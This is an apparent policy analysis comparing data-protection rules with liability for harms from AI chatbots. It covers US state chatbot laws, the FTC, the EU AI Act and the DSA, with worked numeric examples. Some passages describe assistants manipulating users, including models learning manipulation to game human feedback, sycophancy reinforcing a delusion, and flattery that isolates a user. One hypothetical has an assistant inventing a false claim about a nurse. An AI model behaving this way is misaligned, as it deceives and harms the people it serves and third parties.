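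Section 7 makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user" through its chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Ordinary product liability requires a defect, but this clause mentions none. The injured user would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, but not that a better design existed, which is one of the hardest parts of a gradual persuasion case. The clause protects only users, so the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had been talking to ChatGPT before he killed her, would need another legal basis to sue.

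The bill doesn't define "injury", and the clause could be too broad. A provider might be liable when someone reacts badly to accurate medical information. Some companies would probably respond by refusing to discuss health. A state can't repeal Section 230 or the First Amendment, so providers could still raise both as defenses.

Users could sue over data violations much more easily than over injuries. A violation of Section 2 entitles a user to $5,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, and the bill declares the violation itself an injury. If a provider used chats to choose one ad for each of 100,000 users, it could owe $500 million. Illinois had a similar problem with its biometric privacy law after its supreme court ruled in 2023 that every fingerprint scan could count as a separate violation. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, estimated that it might owe $17 billion,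 and the legislature limited damages the next year.

A breach of Section 4 carries no such payment. If a provider leaves a dangerous feature on for a 14-year-old, only public officials can sue over the breach itself. The child can sue under Section 7 only after being hurt.

### How many enacted laws limit data

Few of the laws that states have passed go as far on data. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in late August, including some from 2025. By November the Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes the tracker, had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for 2026. States have since enacted at least three laws beyond those 16: California's SB 1119, New York's S.9051 and a temporary California ban on toys that contain companion chatbots (listed as SB 867 in Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*).

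| Feature | Laws that clearly have it, out of these 19 |
|---|---|
| Duties on design or behavior, including notices | At least 16 |
| A right for individuals to sue | At least 6 |
| Limits on how companies use or share users' data | At least 3 |

The six measures with a right to sue are California's SB 243, SB 867 and SB 1119, and one law each in New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington. Student Privacy Compass (2026) records the right in four of them; SB 867 and SB 1119 came later. The three measures with data limits are Utah's HB 452, SB 1119 and S.9051. Only SB 1119 clearly belongs in all three rows.

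Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four common principles: disclosure, extra protection for minors, crisis protocols and limits on posing as a professional. Data limits aren't among them. Tobey and colleagues also count at least eight state laws on mental health bots, most of which the tracker leaves out, so the total number of chatbot laws depends on the definition used.

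Data protection is more common in proposals than in enacted laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists it as one of six themes in that year's bills. Legislators may find it easier to agree on a suicide protocol, which most large providers already have, than on limits that would reduce those companies' advertising revenue or training data.

The laws also differ in how they assign liability. New Hampshire's HB 143 makes a provider liable for endangering a child if its system "knowingly" encourages self-harm, drug use or other harmful conduct, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). This is close to pure output liability, but a court will have to decide what it means for software to do something knowingly. Connecticut avoids that question by making it illegal to offer minors a companion bot that is foreseeably capable of certain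 harmful interactions, whether or not any have taken place.

### Four laws compared

California's SB 243 and New York's S-3008C were among the first laws on AI companion chatbots. Utah's HB 452 covers mental health chatbots. SB 1119 has some of the strongest data rules of any 2026 law.

| Law | Limits on data | Duties on design and behavior | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | None on how companies use chats | Suicide protocol and AI notice; for known minors, break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content | An injured person can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |
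| New York S-3008C (2025) | None | Suicide protocol; notice at the start and every three hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | No selling or sharing of identifiable health information, with exceptions; no use of chats to tailor ads | Notice that the chatbot is AI; labels on ads | State only |
| California SB 1119 (2026) | For children, memory off by default, no sale of data, and limits on ads and reuse | Crisis protocol, time limits, risk assessments, audits, and measures against 14 kinds of behavior | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child; a harmed child can sue over most of the design duties |

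The early chatbot laws had little to do with data. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to leave all personal information out of their annual reports on crisis referrals, but it doesn't restrict what they do with users' conversations. New York's 2025 law involves data only in its definition of an "AI companion", which, according to Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, simulates a sustained relationship by, among other things, retaining data from earlier interactions. A provider that switched memory off might therefore escape the duty to have a suicide protocol.

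Most of SB 1119, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), takes effect on July 1, 2027. It requires "persistent conversational memory" to be off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. The rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17, who can return to old chats if the company doesn't build a lasting profile from them. Information needed for a child's safety doesn't count as memory, so an assistant could still connect two worrying messages sent days apart.

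The law also lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the protections for children. An adult who dislikes showing ID could then use an assistant without memory, but the company would need to know that they are an adult before turning memory on.

SB 1119 also regulates replies directly. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering them excessively or discouraging them from taking breaks, none of which depends on stored data.

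Its data rules have gaps. A company may not target ads using personal information from a child's chats, but it may target them using an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. It may use children's data only for a few purposes, but one is to "provide or maintain" the service, and the company will probably argue that training counts as maintenance. The model bill explicitly forbids training on minors' data.

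Children also can't sue over the sections that restrict the sale and reuse of their data. They can sue over the memory default, because it is one of the design duties, but only if they suffered actual harm, which for emotional harm means serious distress. The model bill, by contrast, offers automatic damages for data violations but not for design violations.

One rule requires a company to preserve chatbot conversations for at least three years if it knows they led to a child's death or serious self-harm. It must also preserve the relevant conversations for that long after warning a parent about an imminent risk. This gives families evidence without making the company store every child's chats.

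SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, apparently leaving a gap. The deletion has no date of its own, and California laws normally take effect on the following January 1. So from January to July 2027, neither law would require break reminders for children or measures against sexual content. The general suicide protocol would still apply.

### New York's ban on remembering

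New York went further in some respects when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S.9051 on October 28, 2026. According to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the law bars companies from offering minors a dozen features, including claims to be human, emotional appeals, flattery and sexually explicit content.

One item on the list is a data rule. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from using health or other personal information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, as quoted in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. That overstates the rule, which bars later use of the information but not its storage.

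The rule would prevent a companion chatbot from exploiting the loneliness a user confessed last month, but it would also stop an assistant from remembering a 15-year-old's nut allergy. More seriously, it has no safety exception, so it apparently forbids an assistant from connecting personal warning signs that a teenager gives on different days. OpenAI built its safety summaries to make such connections, and California's law allows them.

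The law will also affect adults. A company may offer the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that a user isn't a minor, so adults who refuse the check would get the restricted version, which can't bring up their personal matters from earlier sessions.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law gives individuals no right to sue. Justine Gluck, who co-wrote the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, told LaCasse that the listed behaviors are "broadly worded and somewhat undefined". For example, an assistant that recommends one novel over another might break the ban on stating "personal opinions". Because many of the listed behaviors concern what a chatbot may say, the law will probably face a First Amendment challenge.

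The Business Council objected to an early draft that covered almost any AI tool giving "ongoing, adaptive responses". The legislature changed the name of the regulated product but kept that description, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Washington's law is similarly broad. Zweifel-Keegan points out that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could end up running a regulated companion.

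### The Federal Trade Commission's general power

The Federal Trade Commission can act without a chatbot law because its founding statute forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

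The agency can use these tests against data practices, designs and statements in the same case. If a companion app promised secrecy and then sold its users' chats, that would be deceptive. A character that threatened to leave a lonely user unless they bought a subscription might be unfair, even if the company stored nothing about the user. The agency would have difficulty showing that the user couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss, since the company will reply that anyone can close an app.

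In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission used its power to demand information for studies, without accusing any company of breaking the law. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, test the chatbots for harm to children, and use personal information from conversations.

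The agency has since opened an investigation that could lead to charges. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. It appears to be examining data practices and safety together, which a European privacy regulator would find harder to do.

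The Federal Trade Commission has broad authority but weaker remedies. It can require a company to change a product, and has made some delete models, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Its priorities also change with its leadership. In 2024 it issued an order restricting Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 it canceled the order, saying it burdened innovation.

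States have their own consumer protection statutes, many with stronger penalties. EPIC and several former federal officials published a guide in 2025 on using these statutes against chatbots. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely largely on such laws, so they don't have to wait for a chatbot statute or the federal agency to act.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation outright. Two of its prohibitions matter for assistants. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

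Either prohibition applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behavior, or has that as its objective, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For the first prohibition, material distortion means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have made.

The companion app that times gambling offers to a user's money troubles could meet all these conditions, since debt may count as an economic situation and gambling losses can be severe. An assistant that flatters millions of people into slightly worse decisions probably wouldn't, because the harm to each person is small. It is doubtful that ordinary loneliness counts as a vulnerable situation, since it is quite different from the examples in the act's recitals, which include extreme poverty and membership of a minority.

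The provider doesn't have to intend the harm, and the recitals state that harm can build up over time, which helps the rule cover gradual persuasion. It is less clear whether "purposefully manipulative" can describe a technique that a model learned in training without anyone intending it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, it can. The guidelines mention that a model may learn to game human feedback through manipulation, as the models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated users did.

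This prohibition is neither a data rule nor ordinary output liability. It applies whether the system used a detailed profile or none. Unlike ordinary liability, it lets a regulator act when harm is only likely, and the fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover doesn't go to the victim. But the regulator has to show much of what an injured user would have to show in court, including an effect on someone's decisions, so a breach is far harder to prove than a breach of the GDPR's storage rules.

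### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how large companies manage risk. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT in 2026.

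A designated service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors, fundamental rights such as privacy, and physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how its algorithms, advertising and data practices contribute to each risk, then take reasonable measures against it. Independent auditors check the work, vetted researchers can request data, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

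If OpenAI found that memory made some users more dependent, it could limit what ChatGPT stores, retrain the model or add warnings. The act doesn't prescribe any of these and leaves the first choice to the company. This flexibility is useful because the causes of the problem vary between models, as the experiments on sycophancy showed. It also lets a company choose the cheapest measure, unless the Commission objects.

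Lawmakers wrote the act with social networks and search engines in mind, so OpenAI could also dispute how far its duties extend to a private conversation that involves no search. The act's threshold also excludes smaller companion apps such as Character.AI, where users' attachment may be strongest.

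## Which harms does each approach prevent?

The small companion apps that fall below the Digital Services Act's threshold are also among the companies least able to pay if a user wins a lawsuit. Ability to pay is one of four factors that Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, used to compare liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984). The others are who knows more about a risk, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to administer. A data rule meant to prevent manipulation is a kind of safety regulation, so the same factors apply to it.

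### Who knows more about the risk

A provider usually knows more than a regulator about how its assistant affects people, because it has the logs and can test two versions of a model on thousands of users. This favors liability, which lets the provider choose the precaution that works best for its product.

A regulator without that information has to set one standard for everyone. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that the best uniform standard suits a company of average risk. Riskier companies then take too little care and safer companies take too much. A limit on memory would have this problem, because a memory profile made some models much more sycophantic and had no significant effect on others.

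The provider's advantage is smaller for harms that develop slowly, because it may never have studied them. Shavell extends the model to a danger that the regulator understands but companies underestimate, which strengthens the case for regulation. An authority that receives complaints about every assistant might notice such a danger before any single provider does.

Whether victims know they have been harmed also matters. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of people who breathe in an odorless carcinogen and don't know they have a reason to sue. Users can read everything an assistant writes, but they can't see a hidden label such as "lonely" or find out whether it influenced an ad.

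### Whether the provider can pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause. A company with $5 million loses the same amount whether a court orders it to pay $5 million or $500 million, so the larger sum gives it no extra reason to be careful. Google and Meta can pay for most injuries their assistants might cause. Character.AI was losing millions of dollars a month when it filed for bankruptcy, and many companion apps are smaller and rent their models from someone else.

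The law could hold the model's supplier responsible too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this arrangement and finds that liability gives companies more reason to invest in safety but also lowers their profits, which leaves them less money to invest. Either effect can be larger. The supplier might also pass the cost on to the app through higher fees.

A legislature could instead require insurance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken them when insurers can't. An insurer could easily check whether an app deletes chats after 30 days, but would have more trouble checking how a companion talks to someone in the third month of use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, in practice, liability operates mostly through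 insurance. If so, providers may concentrate on whatever their insurers can measure, which could include much of what data rules require.

Regulation avoids the problem of providers too poor to pay damages only if the regulator can make them comply. A company that can't pay damages can't pay a fine either. Shavell's model assumes that a company must meet the standard before it may operate. Italy's block on Replika worked roughly like that, but Ireland's fines, which remain mostly uncollected, do not.

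### Whether anyone will sue, and what it costs

Shavell says two common reasons victims don't sue are that the harm is hard to trace to its source and that it is spread over many people. Both apply to assistants. A user who has slowly lost touch with friends may not blame an app, and a million people who each lost $20 to a manipulative ad won't each hire a lawyer.

Lawsuits have a cost advantage because they are needed only after someone is hurt, while a regulator also has to inspect harmless companies. But a suit over an assistant can require experts to read months of chats and reconstruct an old model. Romanosky and Acquisti (2009), in *Privacy Costs and Personal Data Protection*, cite estimates that the administrative costs of liability can equal or exceed what plaintiffs receive. They also point out that checking a company's safeguards in advance can be much easier than measuring the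 harm later. A regulator can check compliance with a data retention limit by inspecting a few companies at random.

### A provider with invented numbers

Shavell's model combines the provider's ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit in one formula. Let *x* be the cost of precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given those precautions, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as low as possible. But if victims sue with probability *q* and the provider has assets *y*, it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*). The provider ignores harm that nobody will sue over and harm that it couldn't pay for.

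In a hypothetical year, a provider's assistant causes 20 injuries, each resulting in $10 million of harm. Four lead to successful suits, so the provider pays $40 million of the $200 million in total harm.

A data rule that prevents 30 percent of the injuries saves society $60 million a year, but it saves the provider only $12 million if successful suits fall in proportion. If complying costs $20 million, society still gains $40 million, but the provider would lose $8 million by taking the same precautions voluntarily.

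If the provider has only $25 million, it loses everything whether it owes $40 million without the rule or $28 million with it, so the rule saves it nothing. Even a free precaution would have to prevent more than 37.5 percent of the injuries before the owners kept any money.

Courts could make the richer provider pay in full by awarding more in successful cases. Shavell calculates the award by dividing the harm by the probability that the company will have to pay. One injury in five leads to payment here, so each award should be $50 million, and four awards would equal the full $200 million. In the United States, the extra $40 million per case would be punitive damages, which courts normally reserve for especially bad conduct. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation might be unconstitutional, and the punitive damages in this example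 are exactly four times the compensation. If only one victim in 20 succeeded, the award would have to be 20 times the harm. Larger awards would not help against a provider with only $25 million, because it could not pay them.

In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. Liability leads the riskier companies to do more than the regulatory minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower. But if liability is so weak that no company would exceed the minimum, adding it to regulation changes nothing.

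A data rule's value depends on which harm it targets. The example assumes that the rule prevents 30 percent of the injuries. If stored data contributed little to them, the same rule might prevent only 2 percent, saving society $4 million at a cost of $20 million.

### An ad aimed at an inferred depression

Suppose a man tells his assistant at 3 a.m. that he can't sleep and food has lost its taste. He never mentions depression, but the system infers it and shows him an ad for an expensive course on how to be happy.

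Data rules directly address the use of a person's inferred depression to target ads. Under the GDPR, that inference is probably health data, and the provider would need the person's explicit consent to use it for ads. The Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with such data. This ban clearly covers social networks but may not cover private conversations with an assistant. In the United States, the People-First Chatbot Bill would ban using chat logs to choose ads, but most states have no such rule for adults.

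Compliance is hard to check. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how auditors assessed the platforms' ad systems. YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers being unable to select sensitive categories, while TikTok's tested whether its system blocked ads with forbidden keywords. Neither method would necessarily detect a system that had inferred from harmless details that someone was depressed.

A limit on stored data would also fail to cover ads chosen from the current conversation. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires consent for ads based on earlier chats. For generic ads, OpenAI relies on legitimate interest to use the current chat, location, device type and time of day, which would include the man's sleeplessness at 3 a.m.

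OpenAI says that ads can't appear near conversations about personal health or mental health. This should protect users if the system recognizes the topic, but OpenAI set the rule itself and can change it. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company has changed its advertising rules four times since March and now accepts some health advertisers.

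Advertisers can also target ads using their own data. Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, reports on tests in which the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the tests, *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), advertisers can upload contact details for OpenAI to match against its users. They can only use a list to reach people if it has more than 25,000 entries. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see who matched, but a company could still try to upload a list of people who had bought books about depression. A ban on using chats for ads would not prevent that, although a ban on selling sensitive data, such as Maryland's, might stop someone from selling the list.

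Liability would do very little here. The ad may be accurate, the man may lose only a few hundred dollars, and he can't tell why he saw the ad. If the advertiser wrote it without the provider's help, the provider could probably also claim immunity under Section 230.

### A delusion reinforced through months of memory

The two approaches are more evenly matched in the case of the man who suspects his neighbors of spying. If the law kept memory off by default or made the provider delete old chats, the assistant couldn't bring up his suspicion when he later asked about a noise in the wall unless he mentioned it again himself. But he might do that, or keep one conversation open for months, and a sycophantic model would still agree with him. The American laws that restrict memory mostly protect minors, and the GDPR doesn't stop an adult from choosing to use memory.

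A lawsuit over a user's illness can challenge the assistant's whole design. If the provider expects to pay for such injuries, it can restrict memory, retrain the model or improve its detection of delusions, whichever works best. But causation is hard to prove, since some people would have become ill anyway.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 users would have developed a severe delusion without the assistant and that the assistant causes 5 more cases. The chance that it caused any given case is one in three. Courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If nothing distinguishes the cases, all 15 people lose, and the provider pays nothing for the 5 injuries it caused. If the assistant had caused 12 extra cases, the chance would be 55 percent, and all 22 people could win, including the 10 it didn't harm.

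Shavell describes an alternative called proportional liability, which courts have sometimes used when several companies sold the same harmful product. The provider would pay one third of the damages in each of the 15 cases, which adds up to the harm from 5 cases. A court would need good evidence on how much assistants raise the risk of delusions, and little exists. Chat logs could help to identify which cases the assistant caused, unless the provider had deleted them to comply with a retention limit.

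### A flattering companion that stores nothing

Suppose a companion app has no accounts and deletes each conversation when the user closes the window. Every evening it tells a woman that she is wiser than her friends, and she gradually stops seeing them.

The app could satisfy data minimization, purpose limitation and any retention limit, so data rules would prevent almost none of this harm.

A user's pushback can make a chatbot less safe within a conversation, even if the chatbot has no stored profile of the user. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When a teenager pushed back on an answer, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. This happened in more than 80 percent of the chatbots when they had no instructions about talking to teenagers. The test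 measured unsafe answers to simulated users, not flattery or injuries.

A design duty would fit this harm better, but California's upcoming duty to limit excessive flattery covers only children, and the woman is an adult. She could sue if she became seriously ill, but not for being lonelier. Because the app deletes everything, she would need screenshots or her own memory to prove what it told her, so its good data practices would make it harder to hold responsible for its answers.

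### A false statement about a third party

Suppose a hospital manager asks an assistant about a nurse who has applied for a job. The assistant makes up a claim that she lost her license for stealing drugs, and she doesn't get the job.

Most data rules don't stop an assistant from inventing a false claim about a person, such as a nurse who has never used it, because it doesn't need stored facts about her to do so. The exception is the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which protects her even though she isn't a user. In 2025, the privacy group noyb cited this requirement in a complaint to Norway's regulator about ChatGPT, which had told a man that he had murdered two of his children. A regulator can order a provider to stop such statements, but removing a false association from a model is difficult. The provider may only be able to block answers that contain the person's name,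 which could also block true answers about someone else with the same name.

Liability works better here than for gradual persuasion because the nurse can point to a false sentence and a lost job. She may still have to prove negligence, as the American radio host's failed case against OpenAI showed. In Germany she could seek an injunction, as other victims of false AI statements have done. Shavell describes the injunction as a kind of regulation that a private person starts.

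Her main difficulty is finding out about the statement, because the manager may never tell her why she was rejected, and the statement exists only in a private chat that the provider may soon delete.

### A leak or sale of chat logs

Output liability doesn't apply to a leak because no reply caused the harm. Victims could sue over careless security instead, but Romanosky and Acquisti explain why American victims of data breaches had recovered very little by 2009. A plaintiff might not know that the company had the data, couldn't easily prove which breach led to an identity theft, and usually got nothing for the risk of future identity theft. Banks did recover the cost of replacing stolen payment cards because that cost was certain and easy to trace. Large class settlements since then have improved victims' chances somewhat, but the harm from exposing a secret about someone's marriage is harder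 to value than the cost of replacing a card.

A legislature can avoid the valuation problem by setting a fixed payment. A 1994 federal law on drivers' records provides at least $2,500, and an appeals court held in 2005 that people didn't have to prove actual damage to receive it. The People-First Chatbot Bill does the same with its $5,000 for data violations. But since 2021, the Supreme Court has required people who sue for damages in federal court to show a concrete harm, even if Congress has set a fixed payment. State courts can have looser requirements.

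Retention limits protect users before anyone has to sue. If people had used a service steadily for four years, a 30-day limit would leave about 2 percent of their messages available to a thief or buyer. The limit wouldn't make a break-in less likely or protect the most recent secrets. A ban on selling logs would only partly address sales like Character.AI's unless it also covered models trained on those logs.

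Security rules can be less reliable than deletion, because a chat that the provider has truly deleted needs no protection. Romanosky and Acquisti warn that a rule requiring a particular technology may lead companies to do only what the rule requires and stop looking for new threats. Encryption, for instance, can keep a thief from reading stored files, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

| Harm | Data rules | Output liability | Better suited |
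|---|---|---|---|
| Ad aimed at an inferred depression | Can ban the inference or its use for ads; may miss the current chat and advertisers' own lists | Rarely applies, because the loss is small and the targeting is hidden | Data rules |
| Delusion reinforced by memory | Can stop old suspicions from returning; miss long chats and a sycophantic model | Can cover the whole design; misses cases where causation is unclear | Neither alone |
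| Flattering companion that stores nothing | Stop almost nothing | Covers serious injury; misses loneliness | Liability, or a design duty |
| False statement about a third party | GDPR accuracy rule may help; other data rules don't | Covers a provable falsehood; misses statements the victim never discovers | Liability |
| Leak or sale of chat logs | Reduce what exists to steal or sell; miss recent chats and trained models | Doesn't apply, because no reply caused the harm | Data rules |

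### What providers might do instead

A data rule may also lead a provider to change something the rule doesn't cover. If the provider of a companion app can no longer use what someone confided last month to keep them interested, it may try giving the app a warmer personality or making sessions longer.

This could cancel out the rule's benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an app earns 10 cents from ads for each hour of conversation, and a ban on using old chats reduces that to 6 cents. People would have to stay about 67 percent longer for the app to earn as much as before. If they do, and the rule makes each hour 30 percent less harmful, total harm still rises by about 17 percent.

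A good objection to this example is that a ban on targeted ads could shorten sessions. A company that wants to maximize profit has probably already made its app's sessions as long as it profitably can. If each hour earns less under the ban, the company has less reason to pay for features that prolong sessions.

The danger is greater for a subscription app. Memory gives people a reason to stay, because a competitor's companion wouldn't know them. Without memory, the company needs another way to keep subscribers, and a more affectionate personality may be an inexpensive one. The four-week British trial suggests this could work, because a friendlier model was more engaging while access to earlier chats made no detectable difference.

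The wording of a data rule can also affect session length. If a rule banned only the use of information from earlier sessions, a provider could keep using everything a person had revealed by never ending the session. New York's twelve-hour limit prevents this for minors.

None of the experiments on assistants measured how companies respond to a data rule. The closest precedent is from 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, and it rebuilt its ad systems to rely more on what people did in its own apps. ChatGPT advertisers could make a similar substitution with their uploaded lists. Meta's response is weak evidence about whether a provider would change an assistant's personality. A regulator could investigate that by making providers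 report average session lengths, and any changes to their models' instructions, before and after a rule takes effect.

Ordinary negligence law doesn't fully solve the problem. Shavell distinguishes how carefully someone does an activity from how much they do it, such as how carefully they drive and how many miles. Courts usually judge only how careful someone was. A jury might decide that a companion app had good safeguards without asking whether its provider should have encouraged people to use it for three hours every evening.

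Strict liability does cover the amount of activity, because the provider pays for the injuries that extra hours of use cause, even if it was careful. The liability clause in the People-First Chatbot Bill would work this way. Under it, a provider would gain no advantage by replacing an assistant's memory with a charming manner if both injured people equally, provided that the victims sued and the provider could pay them.
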